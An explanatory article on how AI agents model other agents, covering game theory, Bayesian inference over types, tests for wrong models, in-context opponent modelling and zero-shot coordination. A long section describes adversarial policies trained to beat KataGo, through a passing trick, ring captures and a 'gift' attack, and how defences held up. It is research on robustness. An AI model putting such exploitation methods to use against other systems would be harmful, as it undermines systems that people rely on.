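# How AI agents model and respond to other agents they cannot fully predict

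## What does it mean for one agent to model another?

Agent modelling is a branch of artificial intelligence that studies how one decision-maker can predict what another will do. Poker programs face this problem, as do self-driving cars that have to judge whether the next car will give way and tutoring systems that have to work out what a pupil has misunderstood. The field takes much of its vocabulary from game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others choose. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, define a model as a function that takes in part of the record of an interaction and returns a prediction about the other party. The prediction may concern the other's next action, its goal or plan, or only a broad class such as "aggressive" or "defensive". They call the party making the predictions the modelling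 agent and the party being predicted the modelled agent. Older writings use the term "opponent modelling" because much of the early work dealt with chess and similar contests, but the modelled agent can also be a partner.

### Agents, histories and policies

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) defines an agent as an entity that receives information about its surroundings and chooses actions to reach a goal. The goal is usually to collect as much reward as possible, where reward is a number the designer assigns to events. A chess program, for example, is an agent that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

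The history is the record of what has happened so far. In a repeated game between two players, it is the list of both players' earlier moves. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history. "Do whatever the other player did last time" is a policy, and so is "toss a fair coin". A policy also covers histories that never occur, so even someone who has watched an agent for a long time has seen only how it acts in the situations that arose.

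### Two games

In matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails and then reveal it. If the coins match, the player called Even wins one point and the other, called Odd, loses one. If they differ, Odd wins one point and Even loses one. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one player gains exactly what the other loses, so each player has a strong reason to be hard to predict.

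The prisoner's dilemma is a different sort of game. Each player either cooperates or defects, and the usual payoffs are these, with the row player's points first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player 5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects, so it is the better choice either way. But if both defect, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. The two players' points add up to 6, 5 or 2 depending on the outcome, so the game is not zero-sum, and the players can gain or lose together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, who had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker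 later came up with the story of two prisoners in separate cells, each with an offer to confess.

When the game is repeated, it becomes the iterated prisoner's dilemma, and players can reward or punish each other's earlier moves. With these payoffs, taking turns exploiting each other earns each player an average of 2.5 points a round, less than the 3 points from steady cooperation. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made this version famous with a computer tournament. *The Morality and Practicality of Tit for Tat* recounts that each program played 200 rounds against every other entry, against itself and against a program that moved at random. The winner was tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Winning does not make it the best policy in general, because any policy's score depends on the policies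 it plays against.

### Best response and Nash equilibrium

An agent can act on a prediction by choosing its best response, which is the policy that earns the most if the prediction is right. Suppose Even expects Odd to show heads 60 per cent of the time. Even's best response is to show heads every time, which would win 60 per cent of rounds and lose 40 per cent, for an average gain of 0.2 points a round. People who try to choose at random tend to switch sides too often, so an attentive opponent can gain a similar advantage in real play.

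In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent doesn't need to predict the other player's move, because defecting is the best response to either one. In the iterated game, the best response depends on the other player's whole policy. Albrecht and colleagues use two simple policies as examples, "Coop", which always cooperates, and "Grim", which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. The best response to Coop is to defect in every round and collect 5 points each time. Against Grim, an agent that always defects gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, while an agent that always cooperates gets 3 in every round. If each round is followed by another with probability *d*, the expected total is 3/(1 − *d*) for always cooperating and 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*) for always defecting. Cooperating is at least as good whenever *d* is one half or more.

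A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which each policy is a best response to the others, so no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. Matching pennies has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players show heads with probability one half. If Odd favoured heads, Even would do best to always play heads, and Odd would then want to switch to tails, so no uneven pair of policies is an equilibrium. In the single-round prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect. The iterated game with an uncertain end has many equilibria. Two players who always defect are in equilibrium, and so are two Grim players if *d* is at least one half.

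An equilibrium can sometimes serve as a forecast of what another player will do. But when a game has several equilibria, the theory alone does not determine which one the other player has in mind, and a real player may not be following any of them. Albrecht and colleagues give an example of how assuming too much about an opponent can hurt performance. In a simplified soccer game, one learning program assumed that its opponent would always make the most damaging move. It learned a solid all-round policy, but when it trained against a hand-built opponent with weaknesses, it failed to exploit them. A program that made no such assumption and learned from its own results did better against that opponent.

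### From counting moves to weighing hypotheses

The oldest method of modelling others is fictitious play, which George Brown described in 1951. Each player counts how often the other has chosen each action, treats those frequencies as the probabilities for the next round, and plays the best response to them. Game theorists first used it to calculate equilibria. Chess programs long relied instead on minimax, which chooses the move that turns out best against the most damaging reply and needs no knowledge of the particular opponent. According to Albrecht and Stone's survey, researchers in the 1980s and 1990s pointed out that real players have limits and habits, and that a program could do better than minimax by taking these into account. Similar work developed separately in poker, robot soccer, automated negotiation and dialogue systems. The survey brings together work from all these fields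 and sorts the methods into seven families.

Frequencies are a crude model because they leave out what each action was a response to. But there are far too many possible policies to consider every one instead. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, there are 349,525 different histories that could precede a round. A policy that never randomises picks one of two actions for each history, so the number of such policies has more than 100,000 digits.

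Modelling agents therefore often work with a short list. Each entry is a type, meaning one hypothesis about the policy that the other agent follows. The economist John Harsanyi brought types into game theory in 1967. The modelling agent begins with a prior, which is the probability it gives to each type before it has seen anything. After each observed action it works out a posterior, the revised probabilities, by Bayes' rule:

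posterior of a type = (prior of the type × probability that the type gave to the observed action) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all types)

Suppose Even considers two types of Odd, a fair type that shows heads half the time and a biased type that shows heads 80 per cent of the time, and gives each a prior of 0.5. Odd then shows heads three times in a row. That run has a probability of 0.125 under the fair type and 0.512 under the biased type. The equal priors cancel, so the posterior of the biased type is 0.512 ÷ (0.125 + 0.512), or about 0.80. Even weights each type's chance of heads by its posterior and predicts a 74 per cent chance of heads in the next round. The posteriors then become the priors for that round.

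This kind of reasoning also lets an agent weigh the benefit of learning another's type against the possible loss. Albrecht and colleagues consider an agent that plays ten rounds against either Coop or Grim and gives each a prior of 0.5. The agent can't tell them apart by cooperating, because both respond by cooperating. A single defection would reveal the type, but Grim would then defect for the rest of the game. Suppose a lone defector gets 5 points and the player it exploits gets 0, while mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. An agent that defects from the start gets 50 points against Coop and 14 against Grim, an average of 32. An agent that cooperates throughout gets 30, and one that defects only in the last round is guaranteed 32. Albrecht and colleagues use harsher payoffs of 0, −5, −1 and −3 for the same outcomes. Defecting from the start then averages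 −13.5, compared with −10 for cooperating throughout, so the agent does worse on average by testing the other player at the start.

### What a prediction can be about

An agent can try to predict another agent's next action, the probability of each action the other might take, or the outcome of an interaction, such as who wins or how many points each side collects. Being good at one of these tasks does not make an agent good at the others.

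An agent can know the probabilities of another agent's actions, and the average outcome, without being able to predict the next action. Suppose Even plays matching pennies against an opponent who tosses a fair coin. A forecast of one half for heads is exactly right, and Even's average payoff is zero whatever Even does. But nobody can predict the next toss more often than chance allows, so Even gains no points from having the perfect forecast.

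Fictitious play has the opposite problem. When two programs use it against each other in rock-paper-scissors, the share of rounds in which each plays rock, paper and scissors approaches one third, which is the equilibrium, but the sequence of moves is not random. In the first ten rounds, which Albrecht and colleagues list, both programs play scissors from the fifth round to the ninth. In each program's model, the probability that the other will play scissors is 0 before the first of these five rounds, then 0.20, 0.33, 0.43 and 0.50 before the next four. The programs drew all five rounds, although a player who had noticed the run could have won with rock.

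A forecast can be right in every round and still not help an agent decide what to do. Suppose an agent cooperates with an unknown partner that it takes to be Coop. It will predict cooperation and see it every time, even if the partner is in fact Grim. The agent cannot learn from these correct forecasts how Grim would respond to a defection, which it might want to know before trying one. Sometimes, though, a rough prediction is enough. A program that can tell only that its opponent is "defensive" may already have a strategy that works against defensive players, so it does not need to predict individual moves.

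### Where predictions fail

The other agent may not match any hypothesis the modelling agent considers. Suppose Odd alternates heads and tails, and Even still has only the fair and the 80 per cent type on its list. After twenty coins, Even will be about 99 per cent sure that Odd is the fair type, although Odd's choices follow an obvious pattern. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the types on the list, so, as Albrecht and Stone note, the posterior cannot show that the whole list is wrong.

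An agent's past behaviour may not determine how it will act in new situations. A single game of ten rounds passes through ten of the 349,525 possible histories, and policies that agree on those ten can differ on all the rest.

Prediction is also difficult when the other agent reacts to the prediction, or to what the modelling agent does because of it. If Odd finds out that Even expects heads, Odd shows tails. This difficulty can arise without any agent intending it. In *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2022) describe a "moving-target problem" when several agents learn at once, in which the best policy for each agent changes as the others' policies change.

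Finally, the other agent may be more capable than the one modeling it. If a club player could predict every move of a much stronger chess program, the player could play those moves and would be just as strong. Because the player is weaker, many of their predictions will be wrong, but they may still be quite sure that they will lose.

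## How does an agent build a model of another and notice that it is wrong?

Methods for modelling another agent differ mainly in how much they assume about it. A strong assumption lets the modelling agent make useful predictions after a few observations, but those predictions can be badly wrong if the assumption is false.

### Counting in context

Fictitious play assumes that the other agent's action probabilities stay the same from round to round. Against an opponent who alternates heads and tails, its forecast settles near one half, as it would against a fair coin. The usual remedy is to keep a separate count for each situation. If Even keeps one tally for the rounds after Odd showed heads and another for the rounds after tails, it can predict the alternation perfectly after a few rounds.

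The number of tallies grows quickly, though. An agent that uses the last *n* observations, each with *m* possible values, may need *m*ⁿ tallies. A round of matching pennies has four possible outcomes, so looking back five rounds takes 4⁵ = 1,024 tallies, most of which would stay empty in a match of a few hundred rounds. Albrecht and Stone describe programs that adjust how much of the history they use. One keeps counts for many subsets of recent events and predicts from whichever subset gives the most definite forecast. A poker program by Ganzfried and Sandholm starts from equilibrium probabilities and shifts them towards the frequencies it observes, so it has a reasonable model before it has any data. Other programs give recent actions more weight in case the opponent is changing, but each forecast then rests on fewer observations.

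*Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) also applies fictitious play to language models. A language model reads the record of earlier negotiations and simulates the opponent, which replaces the usual tally of the opponent's past actions. The simulation captures only the opponent's average behaviour over time, but the paper argues that the learner can still adapt to an opponent whose policy changes. When the record leaves the opponent's response uncertain, the simulated opponent tends to respond in ways that favour the agent using it.

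### Updating a list of types

Because each type is a complete policy, an agent that updates its beliefs over a list of types can plan for new situations after only a few observations. It has to assume that the right type, or one close to it, is on the list.

Even then, the agent may never learn which type it faces. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, prove that the agent's predictions eventually become accurate if the true type is on the list and never changes, and no type has a prior of zero. They also give an example in which the agent predicts well but stays unsure of the type. Two types both cooperate as long as the agent does. When the agent defects, one type switches to permanent defection with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5. If the types have equal priors and the other player switches right after the agent's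 first defection, the posterior probability of the second type rises to 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.83. It stays there for the rest of the game because both types now always defect.

The standard calculation also assumes that the other agent's type never changes. Suppose a player switches at random between a type that always chooses A and a type that always chooses B. Once the player has chosen both actions, each type has been wrong at least once, so both have a likelihood of zero and Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero. The agent can avoid this by adding up the probabilities that each type gave to the observed actions instead of multiplying them, but then it may never become certain of the true type. Suppose a player always chooses A, and the agent's list contains only that type and one that chooses A or B with equal chance. In each round the true type gains 1 and the other gains 0.5, so the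 agent's belief in the true type stays at two thirds however long the game lasts.

A list of types can be useful even if it doesn't include the other agent's exact type. Albrecht and Stone report that a program by Barrett and colleagues did well in a pursuit game on a grid even when the other agents matched none of its types, as long as it had types that were similar enough.

### Reasoning about the other agent's reasoning

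An agent with no record of another's behaviour can try to predict the other by simulating its reasoning. In level-k reasoning, a level-0 player does not reason about others, and each higher level plays the best response to the level below. Suppose a level-0 Odd shows heads 60 per cent of the time. A level-1 Even always shows heads. A level-2 Odd expects this and shows tails, so a level-3 Even also shows tails, and a level-4 Odd shows heads. If Even assumes Odd is at level 0 when Odd is at level 2, Even loses every round.

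The method assumes that the other player chooses the best action given its beliefs, and that it reasons less deeply than the modelling agent. Albrecht and Stone cite a study by Camerer and colleagues, who fitted a model of this kind to a large amount of data on human play and found an average reasoning depth of 1.5. In experiments with artificial agents, de Weerd and colleagues found little benefit from reasoning deeper than level 2 in games such as repeated rock-paper-scissors. Researchers have also measured the reasoning depth of language models.

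Interactive POMDPs extend this to agents that are unsure about both their surroundings and each other. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, describes an agent that cannot see the full state of the world and acts on how probable it thinks each state is. In the interactive version, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi published in 2005, the state also includes models of the other agents. Some of these models are simple rules that turn a history into action probabilities. Others are interactive POMDPs themselves, with their own beliefs about the first agent. To choose an action, the agent solves each candidate model's decision problem, including the problems nested inside it. The nesting stops at a fixed depth, where the modeled agent treats everyone else as random noise. With ten candidate models at each of three levels, there are a thousand problems to solve at the lowest level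 alone.

A model fitted to past play also falls behind when the opponent is learning. *Model-Based Opponent Modeling* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) tries to predict how such an opponent will change. The program first fits a level-0 model to past play. It then uses a learned simulation of the game to find the opponent's best replies to the program's own policy, and adjusts the model towards those replies to get a level-1 model. It repeats this for higher levels and weights the resulting models by how well they match the opponent's recent actions. The method outperformed earlier ones in a range of competitive tasks, especially against opponents that were learning or reasoning. However, it needs to know the opponent's rewards while it collects training data, and the paper's bound on its error grows with the number of levels.

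### Learning to summarise other agents

A designer can train a neural network on the behaviour of many agents so that it learns what distinguishes them, instead of writing out types by hand. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2018) presents one such network, called ToMnet. "Theory of mind" is the psychologists' term for the ability to work out what others believe and want. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes ToMnet's three parts. A "character net" turns an agent's behaviour in past episodes into a short list of numbers, and a "mental state net" does the same for the current episode so far. A "prediction net" combines both lists with the present situation to predict what the agent will do next.

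The network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, hold what the training agents had in common, and the summary adds what is particular to the current agent. Rabinowitz and colleagues found that the network came close to the best possible Bayesian inference for simple agents that acted at random. When they trained it on more complex agents with a limited view of their surroundings, it learned to predict behaviour based on false beliefs. The training population in effect replaces the list of types and the prior, so there is no particular reason to expect accurate predictions about an agent unlike any in that population.

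Many later programs use the same approach but need less information. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026), a paper on defending computer networks, points out that most early methods assumed the modelling agent could watch what its opponent did, which network defenders rarely can. Papoudakis and colleagues trained a neural network to work out the opponent's behaviour from the modelling agent's own observations and actions.

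### Inferring a policy from the current interaction

Sequence models, which include language models, read a series of events and predict what comes next. A sequence model trained on games against many different opponents can learn in-context inference, meaning that it adjusts its play to a new opponent during a game without any change to its weights. *In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form Games* (2024) describes a single sequence model that learned from games against a varied set of generated opponents and could then exploit opponents it did not know.

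Such a model contains no explicit list of types, so it is hard to tell whether it has learned how its opponent behaves or just picked up habits that tend to win. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) separated the two with a hide-and-seek game that has the same payoffs as matching pennies. Language models played against programs, and the researchers knew the exact probabilities of each program's next move. After training on examples of good moves, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, won more points. Yet on recorded games, its forecasts of the opponent's next move had an average squared error of 0.131, worse than the 0.052 from answering "50 per cent" every time.

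Xie and colleagues then trained the same small model to forecast the opponent's next move directly. Its error was 0.012 when the prompt included the opponent's type and settings, but 0.052 when it had only the history. After extra training in which half the examples left out these details, its error on new games without them fell from 0.049 to 0.034. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.4 was also better at using a correct model of an opponent than at building one. When the researchers supplied the opponent's actual beliefs, the share of GPT-5.4's choices that matched the best action rose from 66.7 to 96.3 per cent, in a small test of 54 decisions.

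### How an agent becomes confident in the wrong type

An agent can follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still become almost certain of something false. Suppose Even's list has two types of Odd with equal priors, one that shows heads 70 per cent of the time and one that does so 30 per cent of the time. The real Odd shows heads 55 per cent of the time, so neither type is right.

Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 70 per cent type by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 7/3, and each tail divides them by the same number. On average, 100 rounds bring 55 heads and 45 tails. Ten more heads than tails multiply the odds by (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800. An agent that started with even odds would then give the 70 per cent type a probability of 99.98 per cent.

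But a player who really showed heads 70 per cent of the time would average 70 heads in 100 rounds, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 4.6. The observed 55 heads is 3.3 standard deviations below that average. A 70 per cent player would show 55 or fewer heads in only about one in 900 such matches.

Both calculations are correct. The odds only compare the two types with each other, and 55 heads would be even more surprising from a player who shows heads 30 per cent of the time. If Even had included a fair type in the list, the same 100 rounds would have favoured it over the 70 per cent type by about 88 to 1. More data doesn't help if the list stays the same. After 1,000 rounds with 550 heads, the odds would favour the 70 per cent type over the 30 per cent type by more than 10³⁶ to 1, even though 550 is more than ten standard deviations below the 700 heads expected from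 the 70 per cent type.

Even may not notice the mistake from its results. It shows heads in every round, which is also the best response to the real Odd, and it wins an average of 0.1 points a round instead of the 0.4 it expects. If playing a round deducted 0.2 points from Even's score, Even would lose an average of 0.1 points a round but keep playing because it expected to gain 0.2. In about 13 per cent of matches, the real Odd happens to show fewer than 50 heads, and Even ends up favouring the 30 per cent type and showing tails.

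### Testing a model

For this reason, Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy call posteriors "no measure of truth". To find out whether a model is any good, an agent has to compare the model's predictions with what happened, not just with other models' predictions. Counting heads is enough in the example above because the 70 per cent type makes the same prediction in every round. But most models change their predictions as the history grows, and there may be no two rounds that are alike.

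*Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019; first published in 2015) gives a test that works for such models. In each round, the test program draws an action from the model's probabilities, building an invented history alongside the real one. It scores how well each history fits the model and works out the average difference. It then draws more invented histories and scores them the same way to learn how large a difference would arise by chance if the model were correct. If the real difference falls too far out in the resulting distribution, the program rejects the model.

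One of their scores divides the probability of the action taken by the probability of the most likely action. For the type that plays heads 70 per cent of the time, heads scores 1 and tails scores 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43. A player of that type would average 0.83, but Odd actually averages 0.74.

Each score can detect only some kinds of error. Suppose Odd alternates between heads and tails, and Even again mistakes it for the fair type. After 20 rounds Even has seen ten heads, as expected from a fair coin. The score just described also misses the error, because both actions always score 1. A test that counted switches would find 19 out of a possible 19, which a fair coin would produce about once in 524,000 sets of 20 tosses. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy therefore combine several scores. In simulations with players whose action probabilities varied at random from round to round, their test often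 made the right decision in close to 100 per cent of rounds. A score that compared only overall frequencies was very poor by itself at detecting wrong models, because the average frequencies of any two such players become the same over thousands of rounds.

The test did less well in 78 simple games against players that reacted to what the other did. It usually accepted correct models, but it often failed to reject wrong ones. The program only watched, so it could not detect an error about how a player would respond to moves that nobody made. For the same reason, an observer who sees only steady cooperation cannot tell Coop from Grim. When Albrecht and Ramamoorthy had the modelling agent choose moves at random, the test detected many more wrong models, especially when the opponents were decision trees with branches that ordinary play had never reached. It still missed many errors about neural-network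 opponents, some of which differed only very slightly in their action probabilities. Random moves can also harm the agent, as a defection against Grim would.

If an agent keeps rejecting its model, it can try new types or fall back on a cautious policy such as minimax, which does not need a model of the opponent. The agent cannot tell from the test what was wrong with the model or how to repair it, which Albrecht and Stone listed as an open problem.

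Later methods use other signs that a model is wrong. *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024) uses a running estimate of prediction error to detect when an opponent switches strategy. *SOM* (2026), a paper on opponent modelling with language models, mentions a method called UAOM that separates two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the opponent's choices, and epistemic uncertainty from the modelling agent's lack of knowledge. The distinction is useful because an agent can make the same 50 per cent forecast for a familiar opponent who tosses a coin and for an unfamiliar one, but it has reason to doubt its model only in the second case.

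### What happens when both agents adapt

When an agent works out another agent's policy and plays the best response to it, the other agent can influence what it does. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) studies the effects of this in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players got 1 point if they both cooperated and 0 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 points and the cooperator lost 1.

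The researchers trained small sequence models by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards it receives. Each learner played half its games against another learner and half against randomly generated fixed policies. A fixed policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The researchers did not tell a learner which kind of opponent it faced, so it had to find out from the moves.

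Weis and colleagues used two learning methods. A2C adjusts the policy directly towards actions that earned more than expected. Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), which they developed, trains a model to predict actions, observations and rewards, uses it to simulate the next 15 rounds, and shifts the policy towards actions that do well in the simulation. With both methods, the learners ended up cooperating with each other.

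To find out why, the researchers reproduced the process in stages. They first trained an agent against only the random fixed policies. After training, the agent could identify its opponent during the game and move quickly to the best response without any further change to its weights.

They then froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means getting the other player to cooperate while keeping the larger share of the reward. Suppose an extortioner cooperates in three rounds out of four with a partner who always cooperates, and always defects against one who always defects. The partner averages 0.5 points a round by always cooperating and 0 by always defecting, so an agent that looks for the best response will cooperate, even though the extortioner averages 1.25. In the experiment, the PPI extortioner earned about 0.9 points a round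 and the A2C extortioner about 1.25.

In the last stage, two extortioners trained against each other. Within each game, each agent's pressure made the other cooperate more, and training then built this change into their weights until the PPI agents cooperated. The A2C agents also moved towards cooperation at first, but some runs later fell back into mutual defection. In the full experiment, these processes happen at the same time. The fixed policies keep the learners adaptable, which makes them vulnerable to extortion by each other, and their attempts to extort each other lead to cooperation.

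Two further experiments, each an ablation that removes one part of the set-up, support this explanation. In the first, the learners played only against each other. Without a variety of opponents, they had no reason to learn to adapt during a game, and they ended in mutual defection. In the second, the learners still faced the fixed policies, but each was told at the start who its opponent was, including the exact probabilities if the opponent was a fixed policy. The learners no longer had to infer anything from the moves, and they again ended in mutual defection.

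Weis and colleagues suggest that large foundation models could come to cooperate in the same way, since they too adapt in context and train on varied data. Their experiments used only small networks and a single game. In that game, learners that knew whom they were facing ended up with about 0 points a round against each other, while those that had to work it out got close to 1.

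## What happens when a trained agent meets one unlike its training partners?

Many game-playing programs learn by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which a program plays against copies of itself. Self-play provides unlimited opponents of the right strength, but the program trains only on situations that arise between its copies. An agent that behaves differently from those copies can create situations the program never encountered in training.

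In a two-player zero-sum game, a Nash equilibrium policy earns at least its equilibrium payoff on average against any opponent, including one unlike its training partners. In matching pennies, for example, a player who chooses by flipping a fair coin breaks even on average against everyone. Idealised forms of self-play, such as fictitious play, approach an equilibrium in these games. But Go has about 10¹⁷² possible states, and no real program reaches an equilibrium. The shortfall is called exploitability, which is how much more than the equilibrium payoff an opponent can earn by playing a best response to the program's policy. Ordinary matches reveal little about exploitability because ordinary opponents are not looking for the best response.

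### How weak players beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by enclosing it completely. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, became the strongest publicly available Go program. Its neural network suggests likely next moves and estimates the chance of winning from a position, and a search program uses both to look ahead. Go programmers measure the amount of search in "visits" per move. During the search, KataGo predicts the opponent's replies with its own network, so it models every opponent as if it were playing itself.

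In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained programs solely to beat KataGo. Each attacker started from a random network and played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to later ones. The attacker's search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves, so the researchers had to be able to run that network on positions of their choice, but they did not need to see its weights.

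The first attacker exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It left a few stones in an area that KataGo treated as its own, and when KataGo passed, the attacker passed too. Under the scoring rules KataGo had trained with, KataGo got no points for that area because of the stray stones. The attacker was trained with 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search.

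The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. But when they repeated the training against the patched program, they got a second attacker, which lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. This attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. More search helped KataGo somewhat, but the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games at ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

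Both attackers lose to human amateurs. They beat KataGo by reaching positions it misjudges, not by playing Go better. In games it lost to the ring attack, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. It probably misjudges these rings because they seldom arise when it plays itself, so it gets little practice at judging whether they are safe. Extra search doesn't fully correct the error because it uses the same network to judge the positions it reaches.

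The attackers didn't always need an accurate model of KataGo. They normally predicted its moves as if it did no search. Simulating its search in full didn't improve the ring attack in tests up to 128 visits. But when the attacker used the passing trick against KataGo with eight visits, it won 88 per cent of games with the full simulation and 15 per cent with the simpler model.

Two other superhuman Go programs shared KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the ring attacker won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the attacker's games and used it unaided to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

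### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began training it against ring attacks by starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions where one was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47 per cent of 400 games when KataGo used 4,096 search visits per move.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others by training new attackers against each. In one of the others, the researchers repeated the same two steps for nine rounds. They trained KataGo against the latest attacker, mixed with ordinary self-play, and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The other defence changed the type of network. KataGo's convolutional network builds up its view of the board from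 small neighbouring patches, which might explain why it misjudges a ring that stretches across the board. The researchers therefore trained a strong Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, to December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
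| Practice on ring positions, to May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Arms race | Ring, ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Arms race | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Arms race | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason and then needed to take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbade the recapture. KataGo made this mistake even though its network receives information about which moves the rule forbids. More search protected KataGo better against this attack than against rings.

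In the arms race, the final KataGo usually beat all the earlier attackers. The attacker in the fifth and sixth rows of the table was not part of the race and was trained with less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train the defender. It hardly ever won once the defender searched more deeply, so the arms race made KataGo harder to beat. The transformer result rules out convolutional networks as the cause of the weakness. Even the original attacker, which had never played the transformer program before, won 2.5 per cent of its games against it at 512 visits.

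The new ring attacks differed in the size of the ring and in the stones inside it. These differences are slight to a human player, and a novice can learn to defend against all the attacks from a short explanation. KataGo learned to handle the rings it had practised on without learning what they have in common. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since an opponent with the same strengths and way of reasoning gives a program little incentive to explore.

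Later work has made the original attack less effective. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. On 24 games from the ring attacker, this cut the estimated chance that the attack would succeed from 70 to 24 per cent. But Tseng and colleagues had found that although a fixed attack is easy to defend against, a new attacker trained against the defence is hard to stop.

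### Average strength and worst-case strength

In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in an official match in Seoul. He received two free stones at the start of each game, while some analysts had thought a human might need six. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) describes months of preparation and a deciding game that Shin won by concentrating on territory. The Go expert who used the ring attack had given an earlier KataGo nine stones and won. KataGo is stronger than any living player on average across the positions that arise in ordinary play, but an attacker can choose which positions arise.

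The same gap appears in other games. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compared agents in a digital card game that were closely matched when they played each other. Against an opponent trained to exploit them, their results differed by 28 points, although the comparison used only one training run for each agent.

### Private conventions

In ad hoc teamwork, an agent must cooperate with partners it has never met, without joint training or an agreed protocol. In zero-shot coordination, the agent must also do well without adapting during the interaction. Playing a Nash equilibrium does not guarantee good results in these cooperative settings, because a policy can be a best response to a copy of itself and still fail with anyone else.

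Hu and colleagues illustrated in 2020 how trained agents can fail with unfamiliar partners, using a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, both get its payoff, which is 1 point for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they get nothing. A program that trains with its own copies will settle on one of the nine better levers, say the fourth, and collect 1 point every time. A second program trained separately may settle on the seventh. If these two programs then play together, they will score zero, even though each scored perfectly with its own copies. If every training run is equally likely to end on any of the nine, two programs from separate runs will match one time in nine and average 0.11 points.

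Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, trains an agent to do well with a partner whose labels have been shuffled in any way that leaves the game unchanged. In the lever game, this means shuffling the nine levers that are each worth 1 point when both agents choose the same one. An agent that always chooses the fourth lever then matches its partner one time in nine, so it averages 0.11 points even in training. The tenth lever is the only one worth 0.9 points, so it is never shuffled, and agents trained to choose it earn 0.9 every time. Two agents trained separately with other-play will therefore both choose the tenth lever the first time they meet.

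In the lever game, other-play gives up a tenth of a point to coordinate with an unfamiliar partner. It also requires the designer to know which parts of the game are interchangeable, and it works only if the partner makes the same choice. For example, a partner who always pulls the first lever out of habit will never match an agent trained by other-play.

A more common approach is to train one agent with many different partners, so that no single convention works with all of them. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues note in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) that most methods use such a population, and that much of the research concerns how to make it diverse. One method, FCP, draws partners from separate training runs and from different stages of each run, so the agent also practises with beginners. Other methods look for partners that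 call for different best responses, because partners who move differently may still need the same help.

### Unfamiliar partners or unfamiliar situations?

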